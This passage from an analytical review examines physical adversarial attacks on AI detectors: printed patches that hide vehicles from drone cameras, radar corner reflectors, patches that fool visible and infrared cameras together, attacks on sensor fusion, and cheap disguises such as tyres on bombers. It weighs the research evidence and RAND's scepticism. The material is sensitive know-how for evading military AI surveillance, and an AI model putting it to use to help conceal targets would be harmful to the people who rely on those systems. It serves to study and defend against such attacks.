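The non-printability score (NPS) is the sum, over every pixel in the patch, of the distance between the pixel's colour and the nearest colour on a list of printable colours. If a pixel is pure red, (1, 0, 0), and the nearest printable red is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), that pixel adds about 0.24. Without this term, the pattern might depend on colours that the printer would replace with duller ones.

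Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so penalising it produces larger, smoother areas of colour. When Woo and Lee removed this penalty, the patch reduced objectness by an average of only 33%. The reduction was 81% with a penalty weight of 1, and 47% with a weight of 40, which smoothed the patch almost to a single colour. These were digital tests, so printing cannot explain the improvement. A likely reason is that shrinking the patch to the size of a car in a picture 256 pixels wide removes fine detail anyway.

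The roof patch was 1,189 by 841 mm, the size of an A0 sheet. The surrounding patch was three strips on the ground, each 3.2 metres long and 20 cm wide, along three sides of the car. A driver could park inside it without altering the car. Woo and Lee added a version with strips on just the left and right, which they tested only digitally.

All of this assumes a white-box attacker. Du and colleagues argue that this assumption is realistic if the detector comes from open-source code or the attacker can reverse-engineer a copy, and that it shows the defender the worst case. They also computed the patches on photographs of the places where they would use them, 780 of the street and 500 of the car park. A crew on the move could hardly collect hundreds of overhead photographs of every place it stopped.

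### Digital and outdoor results

The digital tests use the average objectness reduction rate, which is the drop in each car's objectness score as a share of its original score, averaged over all the cars the detector originally found. A drop from 0.90 to 0.18 counts as 80%. This measure requires the same picture with and without the patch, which is easy to produce in software but almost impossible outdoors, where the light and the camera position keep changing. The outdoor tests therefore use the objectness score ratio, which divides a car's average score in all the frames with the patch by its average in all the frames without it. A ratio of 0.25 means that the car's average score with the patch was a quarter of its average without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

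Woo and Lee ran their digital tests on pictures of the side street. The table gives their results for test pictures without added weather. "Precision" is mean average precision, which was 56.2% with no patch.

| Placement | Objectness reduction | Objectness reduction, weather in training | Precision, random patch | Precision, computed patch | Precision, weather in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
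| On the roof | 72.59% | 53.76% | 20.0% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| Around the car | 85.51% | 79.37% | 27.3% | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| At both sides | 67.43% | 66.46% | 39.7% | 10.9% | 5.5% |

The surrounding patch reduced objectness most, by 85.51%. However, much of the loss in precision came simply from covering part of the scene. On the roof, a patch of random colours lowered precision by 36 points, compared with 50 for the computed patch.

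Woo and Lee conclude that adding simulated snow, rain, fog and other weather to the training pictures does not improve the patches and may weaken them. Their objectness figures support this for every placement, but their precision figures contradict it. Patches trained with weather lowered precision more than those trained without it in all six comparisons, including three on test pictures with added weather. In Du and colleagues' tests, patches trained without weather did better on both kinds of measure. So training with simulated weather does not reliably help, and whether it does harm depends on the test. Du and colleagues printed only patches trained without it, so its effect outdoors is still unknown.

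The outdoor figures in Woo and Lee's paper come from the same trial as those in Du and colleagues' earlier paper. Woo and Lee's table of outdoor results cites the earlier paper, and all eleven ratios and both video frame totals, 5,225 for the street and 2,126 for the car park, match it. Shrestha and colleagues cite Woo and Lee as independent evidence about physical patches, but the outdoor figures are not independent of Du and colleagues' results.

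On the street, the roof patches produced ratios of 0.197 to 0.343 on the grey and white cars, in sun and shade, parked and moving. The surrounding patch had done best digitally but was less effective outdoors, with ratios of 0.429 on the grey car and 0.748 on the white one, both parked in the sun. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch stays in view and moves with the car, while strips on the ground work only if the car is in the right place among them and nothing hides them. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two measurements of the strips.

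The range of 0.197 to 0.343 applies only to the street. In the car park, the roof patches produced ratios of 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746 on the three cars, although Du and colleagues' digital tests had predicted a stronger effect there than on the street. The drone was 20 metres higher than the balcony, which may have weakened the pattern, but the camera and surroundings also differed. The blue car, which had the lowest ratio, already had a visibly lower score without a patch.

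A patch hides a car only if it pushes the detection score below the detector's threshold. If a car normally scores 0.90 and the threshold is 0.5, a ratio of 0.343 lowers the score to 0.31 and the box disappears, while a ratio of 0.746 lowers it only to 0.67 and the box remains. An operator could recover the first car by lowering the threshold to 0.3, but this would produce more false positives. The ratios are averages over video, so a car with an average score of 0.31 may rise above 0.5 in some frames. As with the stop signs, a system that retains earlier detections may need only a few such frames to detect the car.

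### How much an ordinary sticker hides

Shrestha and colleagues compared each computed patch with an ordinary printed design of the same size and subtracted the ordinary design's success rate from the patch's. Their calculation of the patches accounted from the start for the limits of a real printer, roof and camera at height. Their test set contained 2,534 simulated views of three vehicles, from heights of 19 to 63 metres.

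The patches hid few vehicles. When vehicles carried a computed patch, four detectors, including YOLOv8n (a small version of YOLOv8), missed 2.9% to 6.8% of those they had found without a patch. With the ordinary design, they missed 1.1% to 4.9%. The computed patch never raised the miss rate by more than 2.6 percentage points over the ordinary design, even against RetinaNet, a detector to which the researchers had full access.

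The patches worked better against some segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. In near-vertical views, the attack on one such model, again with full access to the model, succeeded 69.1% of the time at 19 to 30 metres but only 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres.

This seems hard to reconcile with the large falls in objectness that Du and colleagues measured. Part of the difference is in the scoring, since Shrestha and colleagues counted only lost detections. Their patch was also harder to design, because it had to look like an ordinary printed design and work on different vehicles at different heights, whereas each of Du's patches had to work in only one place. A further test on a segmentation model suggests how much generality matters, since printable patches fitted to single pictures succeeded on all 24 pictures tried, while the general-purpose patch succeeded on 41.7%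 of them.

Shrestha and colleagues also photographed printed patches on two die-cast model vehicles, at distances scaled to match the simulated heights. None of 21 attempts within that range succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, but the photographs came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position as a single attempt raises the limit to about 35%. The experiment gives no evidence that printed patches work, but it is too small to rule that out. Shrestha and colleagues report that Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, also found printed patches substantially harder to use from overhead than earlier work had suggested.

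A patch can also reveal the car it is meant to hide. Van Etten pasted 24 computed patches onto vehicles in drone pictures and trained a second detector to look for patches. The patches lowered the vehicle detector's average score from 0.55 to 0.38, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The patch detector scored 0.68, which is 24% higher than the vehicle detector's score on undisguised vehicles. It mostly failed to find two black-and-white patches, scoring 0.13 and 0.12 on them. Van Etten thinks this was because they looked different from the ten patches used to train it. A defender would therefore need to train the detector on varied patches, and an attacker would try to design one unlike any of them.

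### Transfer to newer detectors

Woo and Lee chose YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, partly for its explicit objectness score. An attacker without access to a newer detector would depend on a patch made for another model also working on that one, and most recent evidence on such transfer comes from footage of people at street level.

*AdvSerial* (2026) found that patches transferred well between YOLO models. A patch computed against YOLOv5 succeeded 87.05% of the time against YOLOv2. Patches computed against YOLO models succeeded only 3.81% to 29.90% of the time against Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. Patches computed against D-DETR, a transformer-based detector, succeeded about 74% of the time against YOLO models, while YOLO patches succeeded 16.19% to 61.90% of the time against D-DETR. If this holds for other models, an attacker might do better to compute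 the patch on a transformer.

Other work is more favourable to the attacker. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that patches transferred well across YOLO versions up to YOLOv9 and between YOLO and Faster R-CNN. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that patches for driving scenes stayed effective on YOLOv8, YOLO11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR2. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) found that one type of patch transferred better when learned in the physical scene, lowering other detectors' confidence by an average of 52.4%, compared with 39.1% for patches learned and tested digitally.

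Patches not designed for detectors are much less effective. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches made for image classifiers lowered the mean average precision of Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 by only three to four points. Adding image noise lowered YOLOv8's score from 36.69% to 15.87%, but the comparison did not test noise alone, so the noise may have caused most of the drop.

An attacker who knows the family of the enemy's detector therefore has a fair chance of computing a pattern that transfers to it, at least at street level. Evidence for transfer in aerial images is much more limited, and the small effect that Shrestha and colleagues measured on YOLOv8n is discouraging for the attacker.

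### Patterns over the whole vehicle

A roof patch does little against a drone approaching from the side. Computed camouflage covers most of the vehicle, so part of the pattern is visible from every direction. The pattern comes from calculations on a rendered 3D model, like those behind the turtle and *TACO*, whereas people design dazzle paint by eye.

The result depends on how closely the rendering matches a real vehicle in real light. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) combines two renderers, one that lets the attacker calculate gradients and one that simulates light more faithfully. It claims stronger attacks than earlier methods in both digital and physical tests. *R-PGA* (2026) uses relightable 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many soft coloured blobs whose lighting the attacker can change. Woo and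 Lee also cite a 2025 camouflage method by Liang and colleagues that deals with conflicts between viewpoints, where a change that hides a car from one side may expose it from another.

Realistic colours are another constraint. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) built patterns from polygonal cells in a few colours and tested them on pictures of people. Across several YOLO models, the patterns lowered average precision by a mean of about 37% relative to reference patterns. Camouflage in muted colours can apparently keep some effect on models it was not computed for, but the result may not carry over to trucks, which have very different shapes from people.

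Tests on real vehicles have lagged behind tests on rendered ones. Du and colleagues noted in 2021 that the whole-car attacks they knew of had used simulators and, at most, toy cars. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a digital car that looked normal from the ground but had a road texture, rather than a computed pattern, when seen from above. YOLOv8 missed it in 78 of 80 overhead views, though it also missed the car in 30 of 110 views in which it looked normal. Real paint cannot change with the viewing angle in this way, but a roof painted to match the road would be ordinary camouflage.

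## RAND's test of cameras, radar and combined sensors

A computed pattern is worth using only if it hides a truck better than a net or a barn does. RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, examined this question for the US Department of Defense. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) concluded that computed attacks for hiding objects pose less risk to the department than academic research implies. Such attacks require a lot of knowledge and are hard to deliver, and older methods of concealment are often cheaper and more effective.

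This is the strongest sceptical case so far, because it rests on experiments with several kinds of sensor and a field trial as well as argument. It is dated, though, because the research for RAND's December 2022 report ended in August 2021, before most attempts to fool two kinds of sensor with one patch.

### One valuable asset, three ways to find it

In RAND's scenario, the American side (Blue) is searching for a valuable asset belonging to the enemy (Red). Blue has cameras, imaging radar and signals intelligence (here, intercepted communications). People can examine only a small share of what these sources collect, so AI models examine it first. A fusion system then weighs the detections from all three sources to assess whether the asset is there. People check the positive detections before Blue acts, but nobody checks the negatives, so a false negative would go uncorrected.

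Zhang and colleagues assumed that Red would have to change something in the physical world, such as the paint on a vehicle or the signal it transmits. An intruder in Blue's network could do more damage by other means than by altering images. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that an attacker with network access often has more practical options than computing adversarial examples, though it draws partly on RAND's work.

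The team left out decoys because of limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference. Its findings therefore cover only false negatives and give no reason to think Blue's systems would resist a dummy vehicle, which might be cheaper for Red and would take up the time of the people checking detections.

### How much secrecy protects a model

A real opponent's knowledge probably lies somewhere between the white-box and black-box extremes. To test how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker, Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 photographs, each 32 pixels square, divided equally among ten classes. The classifier labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method under five assumptions about what Red knew. When Red did not have the model, it trained a substitute and relied on attacks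 built against the substitute also working on the original.

| What Red knows | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The whole model, including every parameter | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Red could lower Blue's accuracy by 65 percentage points with full knowledge, and still by 55 with none. When the team also blurred Red's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, Blue's accuracy rose only to 20%.

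Judging by these numbers, secrecy looks like a weak defence, although the report advises Blue to protect its model parameters and training data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in an endnote that disclosure gave Red only a minor advantage in this experiment, and say Blue should weigh the drawbacks of secrecy against the benefit. The experiment probably understates the benefit, because Red could change every pixel and because, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, CIFAR-10 is so uniform that Red's substitute may have turned out very similar to Blue's model. An army that has never seen the enemy's reconnaissance imagery is worse placed than Red, perhaps closer to the attackers whose stickers usually failed against production cars. The team recommended repeating the experiment on the military's own models.

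It also tested two defences for a side that fears a leak. In one, Blue splits its training data, trains several models, uses one and holds the others in reserve until it suspects that Red has stolen the one in use. However, each model then learns from less data, which made Blue more vulnerable to an attacker who knows little about its model. Under the black-box attack, a single model trained on all the data had 18% accuracy, while three models trained on a third of the data each had only 10% to 12%.

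Alternatively, Blue could scramble the pixels of every image in a way that Red would find hard to copy. This made Red's attacks much less effective regardless of what else Red knew. But it reduced the accuracy of Blue's own model by 20%, because the classifier relies on patterns among neighbouring pixels, which scrambling destroys.

If secrecy fails, Blue has to notice the attack and respond. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the contest over radar in the Second World War, in which each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment and whichever reacted faster gained the advantage. They estimate that Blue would need days to weeks to develop a countermeasure and could then install new software within hours. They do not estimate how long Blue would take to notice the attack. That depends on spot checks, statistical warnings and luck, and a patch that hides a vehicle gives Blue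 little reason to start looking.

### A Jeep in the desert

For the camera test, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with some buildings, dense foliage and open high desert. A professional drone photographer filmed the Jeep from heights of 0 to 400 feet (about 120 metres), with and without patches. The team attached one or more patches to the Jeep and laid patches on the ground along its route.

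The researchers ran the footage through three Faster R-CNN detectors, each trained on a different dataset. Two of the datasets, xView and Cars Overhead with Context, consist of satellite pictures of urban and semi-urban areas. The third contains RAND's own drone pictures of a Humvee in a desert. They gave Red full knowledge of the detectors, limited the patches to printable colours, and used the approach behind the turtle to compute one patch that would work at a range of sizes.

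When Zhang and colleagues pasted patches digitally into the three collections, detection fell nearly to zero for every model. The printed patches had much less effect, though from a height of about 100 feet (30 metres) they could make a detector mark the Jeep as two objects. Above that height they had little effect because the camera could not resolve the pattern clearly.

The field result is less precise than the digital one. The report illustrates it with example frames but gives no success rates by height. None of the detectors had a "Jeep" label, and the xView model often labeled the Jeep a building even without a patch. Still, all three models put a box around it in most unpatched frames. Splitting the Jeep into two boxes also falls well short of hiding it, since two boxes would still draw an analyst's attention.

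The height from which patches work is not generally limited to 100 feet. Du and colleagues' patches lowered detection scores from twice that height, and the limit also depends on the lens and camera. With the same camera, a patch seen from 25,000 feet would have to be 250 times as wide as one seen from 100 feet to fill as many pixels. RAND uses 25,000 feet as the height of a plausible surveillance sensor, which might be 250 kilometres from its target. It estimates that Red might need patches the size of football fields.

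A longer lens would make both the pattern and the vehicle clearer. Blue can shrink the image until the pattern blurs but the vehicle is still just recognisable. Zhang and colleagues recommend running several models at different scales, or one model that recognises targets at the smallest possible size. They did not test how well this works. An attacker can account for changes of scale when calculating the pattern, but this leaves less freedom to design it.

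The argument is strongest for surveillance from a distance. A homing drone eventually comes within 30 metres of its target, where the printed patches had some effect. But at 100 km/h it covers that distance in about a second, so most of the aiming is done before it gets that close.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

A patch on a moving vehicle, like the stickers on a stop sign, has to work in frame after frame. Suppose it hides the vehicle from the detector in 99% of frames, which is generous to Red given the outdoor results. The detector then finds the vehicle in one frame out of 100 on average. At 30 frames a second,

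100 frames ÷ 30 frames per second ≈ 3.3 seconds

so the vehicle appears in the output about once every 3.3 seconds. Zhang and colleagues consider that enough for a clever algorithm to build an accurate track.

This calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent, according to an endnote. Even under that assumption, the gaps between failures vary. The chance that the patch works in every one of n frames is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 frames and 5% for 300 frames (ten seconds).

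Real errors are likely to cluster, because neighbouring frames show the same vehicle from nearly the same angle in nearly the same light. Suppose the patch fails for 30 frames at a time, as when the drone briefly passes through a bad angle. At a 99% success rate, one such run would occur every 3,000 frames, with about 99 seconds between runs. A truck moving at 60 km/h travels 55 metres in 3.3 seconds but more than 1.6 kilometres in 99 seconds, and may by then have turned off the road.

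Bunching can also hurt Red, because tracking software may ignore one isolated detection as a likely false positive, but 30 in a row are hard to dismiss. The 3.3-second figure assumes that the detector examines every frame. If it can examine only five frames a second, the average gap becomes 20 seconds even when errors are unrelated. RAND did not measure the pattern of the errors, which also affects how long the vehicle stays hidden.

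### Reflectors in radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image. It works at night and through cloud. Smooth metal surfaces that meet at right angles return strong echoes, so vehicles usually appear as bright shapes. These images are hard for people to read without training, which makes automatic recognition attractive. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAIPAS* that this also makes an attack easier to disguise, because people are less likely to notice a strange bright spot in a radar image than strange paint in a photograph.

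Printed colours are no use against radar. The obvious tool is a corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles that send a pulse back towards its source. A foot-wide reflector can have a radar cross section of 500 square metres, enough to obscure things nearby. Corner reflectors are cheap and portable, and several facing different ways can cover most directions.

Zhang and colleagues tested reflectors in simulation. They used radar images of ten types of military vehicle, which other researchers had inserted into larger scenes, and trained a RetinaNet detector to find and classify each vehicle. Its mean average precision was 57% on unaltered scenes and fell to 32% with a simulated one-foot reflector at the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors at random places in the scene left it at 57%. After the team retrained the detector on scenes with reflectors on the vehicles, the score recovered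 to 56%.

Some of the drop to 32% may come from vehicles that the detector found but misnamed, because the measure requires both a well-placed box and the correct vehicle type. The recovery to 56% is also limited evidence, because Blue retrained against the same kind of centred reflector that it then faced. For a few images, the team calculated the effect of placing three reflectors at every location and found that they worked best close together near one vehicle. It did not test retraining against reflectors that Red keeps rearranging, or against much larger ones.

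RAND's main objection is practical. Reflectors make bright spots that ordinary image-processing software can find without AI, and Blue might respond by sending a camera to look. Red could instead transmit false radar echoes and deceive both the software and a human analyst. Red would have to track Blue's sensor accurately, but it would not need a weakness in the recognition model because the false echoes would exploit radar itself.

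Earlier reflector attacks assumed Red knew which direction the radar would look from and could point the reflectors at it. In later simulations, Lemeire and colleagues calculated positions and orientations that work over a range of directions. They modelled how each reflector's echo changes with the viewing angle, put the simulated echo through the steps a radar uses to form an image, and searched for the arrangement that caused the most errors overall. With four reflectors on and around the vehicle and full access to a radar classifier called AConvNet, the attack had a fooling rate of 69.1%.

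This weakens the argument that Red cannot control Blue's viewing angle. But Lemeire and colleagues also write that attacks on radar recognition have been evaluated only in simulation. Their result shows that careful placement of reflectors can work in a model of radar, but not whether soldiers could place them accurately enough on rough ground.

### Computed noise and ordinary static

RAND's comparison of computed alterations with simpler methods is clearest for signals. Zhang and colleagues tested a model that identifies speakers by voice on Mandarin recordings and measured how four kinds of alteration reduced its accuracy from a baseline of 82%. Accuracy fell to 75% when they made the recordings quieter, 70% when they added computed static too faint to notice, 56% when they added ordinary static, and 32% when they lowered the sampling rate.

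Lowering the sampling rate by 10% seriously degraded speaker identification, though a listener would not notice the change. This simple change would apparently help Red more than the sophisticated computed attack, but the comparison is unfair because that attack was designed to mislead speech-to-text software and the team tested it on speaker identification. On its intended task, it could succeed every time when the attacker altered the file directly. In one of RAND's examples, the software transcribed "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward".

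The team could not repeat that success when it sent recordings over a small radio, because the noise spoiled the automatic transcription of altered and unaltered speech alike. Zhang and colleagues still thought that attacks like FAKEBOB, another team's attack on speaker recognition, might be approaching military usefulness. They cite its success rates of 70% to 100% over the air using only queries to the target, though this was in a quiet laboratory with the microphone next to the loudspeaker.

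### Why a vote among sensors can fail

In their report, Zhang and colleagues were most optimistic about sensor fusion. They wrote that attacks were "currently limited to a single modality" (one type of sensor) and that combining several sensors would probably defeat them. For instance, a patch on a roof has no effect on an intercepted radio message. The benefit depends on how the system resolves conflicting sensor data.

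The simplest rule is a majority vote. Suppose each of three sensors misses a real target 10% of the time and reports a target in an empty scene 5% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. Two rules then give very different results:

| Situation | Error if two of three must agree | Error if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Real target, no attack | 2.8% missed | 0.1% missed |
| Real target, one sensor always fooled | 19% missed | 1% missed |
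| Real target, two sensors always fooled | 100% missed | 10% missed |
| Empty scene | 0.7% false alarms | 14.3% false alarms |

Requiring a majority keeps false alarms rare, but if Red fools one sensor, both of the others must detect the target. If Red fools two, the system misses the target however clear the third sensor's evidence is. The majority rule therefore fits poorly with RAND's own scenario, which assumes only that at least one of the three sensors will detect the asset. Accepting any single detection avoids this problem but produces 20 times as many false alarms, and a decoy then has to fool only one sensor.

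The errors may also be related, since darkness, an odd viewing angle or an unfamiliar object can confuse several models at once. If one sensor usually misses the target for the same reasons as another, the true miss rate for the majority could be close to the 10% of a single sensor.

### The Uber crash

Zhang and colleagues used a civilian accident to show how sensors can fail together. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In its 2019 accident report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software had recorded.

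Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. From 5.2 seconds, the labels came from lidar and alternated between "other" (an unknown object) and "vehicle", then changed to "bicycle", briefly back to "other" and again to "bicycle". Whenever the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions. It treated an "other" as stationary and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane, so it kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's way.

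The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had designed the software to delay braking for one second and relied on the operator to take over. She had been looking down for about five seconds. The car was travelling at 39 mph when she began to steer, 0.02 seconds before it hit the pedestrian.

According to Zhang and colleagues, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect the pedestrian correctly. They argue that a case that is unusual for one sensor can also be unusual for another, so a majority vote could reject the sensor that is right. They also concluded that the software was relying on individual sensors instead of fusing their data.

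The warning about voting is sound, but the crash is a poor illustration of it. NTSB states that the software did fuse the three sensors, giving priority to certain sensors and to recent observations, and does not describe a vote. Radar and lidar both detected something in the road more than five seconds before impact. The pedestrian becomes visible in the camera's recording about two seconds before impact. The software had enough evidence that an object was there, but lost the evidence of its movement whenever it reclassified the object.

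Zhang and colleagues recommend a remedy well suited to this failure, in which a fusion system keeps a running model of the objects around it and matches each new detection to one of them by position, regardless of its label. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and the RAND report cites the NTSB's finding that this version would have prevented the collision.

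The crash also suggests a weakness that Red could exploit. If a system discards an object's history whenever its label changes, a patch that made the label alternate between "truck" and "building" could stop the system from working out where a truck was going, without hiding the truck. The printed patches that split the Jeep into two objects might cause similar trouble for a tracker.

### One patch for a camera and a heat sensor

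When Zhang and colleagues finished their research, it was reasonable to say that attacks worked on only one type of sensor at a time. A thermal infrared camera records the radiation a surface gives off, so colours that mislead an ordinary camera may hardly show up. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains that hot or cold materials cannot directly reproduce the detailed textures used in attacks on ordinary cameras. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) supports RAND's inference, stating that a physical attack on only the visible-light or only the infrared sensor does not work against a detector that uses both.

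But infrared has its own weaknesses. In *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, Wei, Yu and Huang (2023) attached thermal insulation to objects so that part of the surface looked colder or warmer than normal to the detector. They computed the shape and position of the insulation, and making a patch took half an hour. A truck crew could probably do the same if it had a detector to compute the shape against.

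A patch's outline can appear in both visible and infrared images. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) used this to compute a single shape that lowers the scores of a visible detector and an infrared detector together, balancing the two so that success against one did not weaken the attack on the other. The attack succeeded 73.33% of the time against YOLOv3 and 69.17% against Faster R-CNN, and the researchers also tried it with real cameras at different angles and distances. By 2023, the claim that attacks were limited to one type of sensor was no longer true of visible and infrared cameras.

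*CDUPatch* (2025) applied the attack to vehicles. Different colours absorb different amounts of heat, so a printed pattern can also produce an infrared pattern. The method uses a model to predict how each colour will look in infrared, then adjusts the colours to deceive both the visible-light and infrared detectors. On a real car, the patch kept detection scores below 0.5 in both kinds of image against several backgrounds and from the front, side and rear. The results varied with physical conditions, and *CDUPatch* claims robustness only within a reasonable range of them. Still, the test is direct physical evidence against relying on a camera and an infrared sensor to check each other.

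Heat absorbed from sunlight is an unreliable ingredient, since it changes with cloud, wind and time of day. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, therefore built their patch from materials that differ in emissivity, which is how readily a surface gives off heat radiation. The power radiated by each square metre is

j = εσT⁴

where ε is the emissivity, σ is a constant and T is the absolute temperature. Polished aluminium, with an emissivity of about 0.15, radiates one sixth as much as a ceramic with an emissivity of 0.90 at the same temperature. If both get warmer together, both radiate more, but the ratio stays the same. Aluminium can carry a dark coating and still look cold in infrared, which lets the attacker choose the visible and infrared patterns partly independently.

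The constant ratio is an idealisation, because a surface that radiates poorly also reflects more heat radiation from its surroundings. If the car is at 27°C and the surroundings it reflects, mostly clear sky, radiate as if at −23°C, the reflection makes the ceramic look only about 1.7 times as bright as the aluminium, instead of six times. If the surroundings were as warm as the car, the contrast would disappear. Huang and colleagues assume that the car is warmer than its surroundings and that its own radiation dominates.

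The researchers searched for the best arrangement of about 20 materials in a dartboard-like pattern, limited to 30% of the box around the vehicle. On drone images, the patches succeeded 64.1% of the time against Faster R-CNN and 81.7% against YOLOv8, the lowest and highest rates, while random patches succeeded 1.9% to 11.2% of the time. Patches computed for one model fooled another 36.3% to 62.7% of the time. In simulated snow, desert and city scenes, the average success rate was about 56.5%. All of these results come from altered or simulated images.

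Against YOLOv5, the patch succeeded in 64.2% of visible images and 76.8% of infrared images. If both figures come from the same scenes, the two sensors must have failed together in 41% to 64.2% of them. A fused system that accepted a detection from either sensor would therefore still find the vehicle, but only in 36% to 59% of scenes.

### Attacks on the fusion step

The patches described so far are designed to fool each sensor separately. Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, attacked the process that combines the sensors' images. Many detectors line up the visible and infrared images and then merge the evidence at each position. If the truck's position differs slightly between the two images, the detector may merge the visible truck with empty infrared background, and then neither part gives it a strong signal.

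The method combines this shift with a visible patch that resembles rust, dried mud or a stain. Based on the target's size, it chooses the smallest shift that will move the infrared evidence into a different cell of the detector's internal grid. To produce the shift, the software erases the target from the infrared image, fills in the background and pastes the target back a little to one side.

A crew cannot apply this shift to a truck. Zhu and colleagues justify it as a model of the mismatch that arises when two sensors with different exposure times or frame rates record a moving scene. It is therefore a useful warning that fusion software can apparently fail when its sensors report slightly different positions. To use the shift as an attack, Red would need either access to the image files or a mismatch that it can neither create nor control.

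Their paper also notes that earlier patches for both sensors tended to need extreme colours, such as solid blocks of black and white, to produce strong infrared contrast, and people notice such colours at once. In RAND's scenario, this visibility would help Blue only if people also checked some of the images in which the software found nothing.

Part of RAND's case still holds despite these attacks. Cameras and infrared sensors both look at a vehicle's outer surface, so a carefully chosen covering can affect both. Radar responds to the shape of metal parts, and the evidence that attacks work on radar recognition models comes from simulations. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a review of the field, argues that developers should test the combined sensors together, because results for each sensor alone are a poor guide to how the whole system performs. For RAND's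 three sources, such a test would also have to include ordinary concealment. If a Red crew turns off its radio, signals intelligence has nothing to intercept, and a majority vote then requires both the camera and the radar to find the truck.

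## Tyres, dazzle paint and disguises that hide real targets

RAND judged that older methods of concealment are often cheaper and more effective than computed patterns. Some cheap disguises leave the target visible to people and, if they work at all, fool the model because its training images contained nothing like them.

### Eight Marines and a robot

The best-known test involved a robot from Squad X, a DARPA programme to help infantry squads notice what is around them. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, recounts it in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), based on an account by Phil Root, a DARPA official. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the robot to provide training data. On the seventh day, they played a game in which any Marine who touched the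 robot undetected would win.

All eight Marines succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him. Scharre attributes the robot's failure to distributional shift, in which a model has to interpret data that differs from what it was trained on. The robot had learned to recognise people walking, so it did not recognise a Marine doing somersaults.

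The Marines had supplied the model's training data, so they knew exactly what was in it, though they knew nothing about the model's parameters. An enemy rarely knows that much. The published account is also second-hand and includes no figure for how often the robot detected people who walked up to it normally. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not show what AI could do in 2023, and a model trained on far more varied footage might well recognise a somersault.

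Root thought vehicles were easier to recognise than people because a tank keeps its shape when it moves, but that is true only if the crew doesn't alter the shape. Crews in Ukraine have since changed their tanks' outlines about as much as a box changes a Marine's, by building hangar-shaped shells of corrugated metal over them to protect them from drones.

### Tyres on bombers

In August 2023, satellite pictures showed Tu-95 bombers at Engels, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine, with tyres laid across their wings and fuselages. Tyres later appeared on other aircraft, including Su-34 strike jets. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to physically protect the aircraft from drones. The War Zone, an American defence news site, suggested in 2023 that they might confuse image-matching cruise missiles by breaking up an aircraft's infrared signature. It added that nobody knew how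 well this would work.

The timing fits both explanations. Ukraine had received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG missiles, which find their targets with infrared cameras, and had begun using a land-attack version of its Neptune missile, which reportedly does the same. But Ukrainian drones had also attacked Engels many times.

At a public discussion in September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called tyres a "classic unclassified example" of a change that makes it hard for many computer-vision models to identify a plane from above (CSIS transcript, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*). The same day, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presented her remark as official confirmation of Russia's motive.

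Moore had not gone that far. In that passage she was talking about models that sort through large amounts of imagery and how slowly developers update them, and she mentioned neither Russia nor missiles. Her remark is informed testimony that tyres cause trouble for such models, but she gave no figures, and it does not show that any missile missed a bomber. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* later called it "anyone's guess" whether the tyres work, and noted that Russia has not said either way.

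### A stored picture and a trained detector

Image-matching seekers and trained detectors can both fail on a bomber covered in tyres, but for different reasons. An image-matching seeker carries a reference picture or outline that planners load before launch. Near the target, its camera records the scene, and software moves the reference across the new picture in search of the best fit. A simple measure of fit is the correlation coefficient:

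r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

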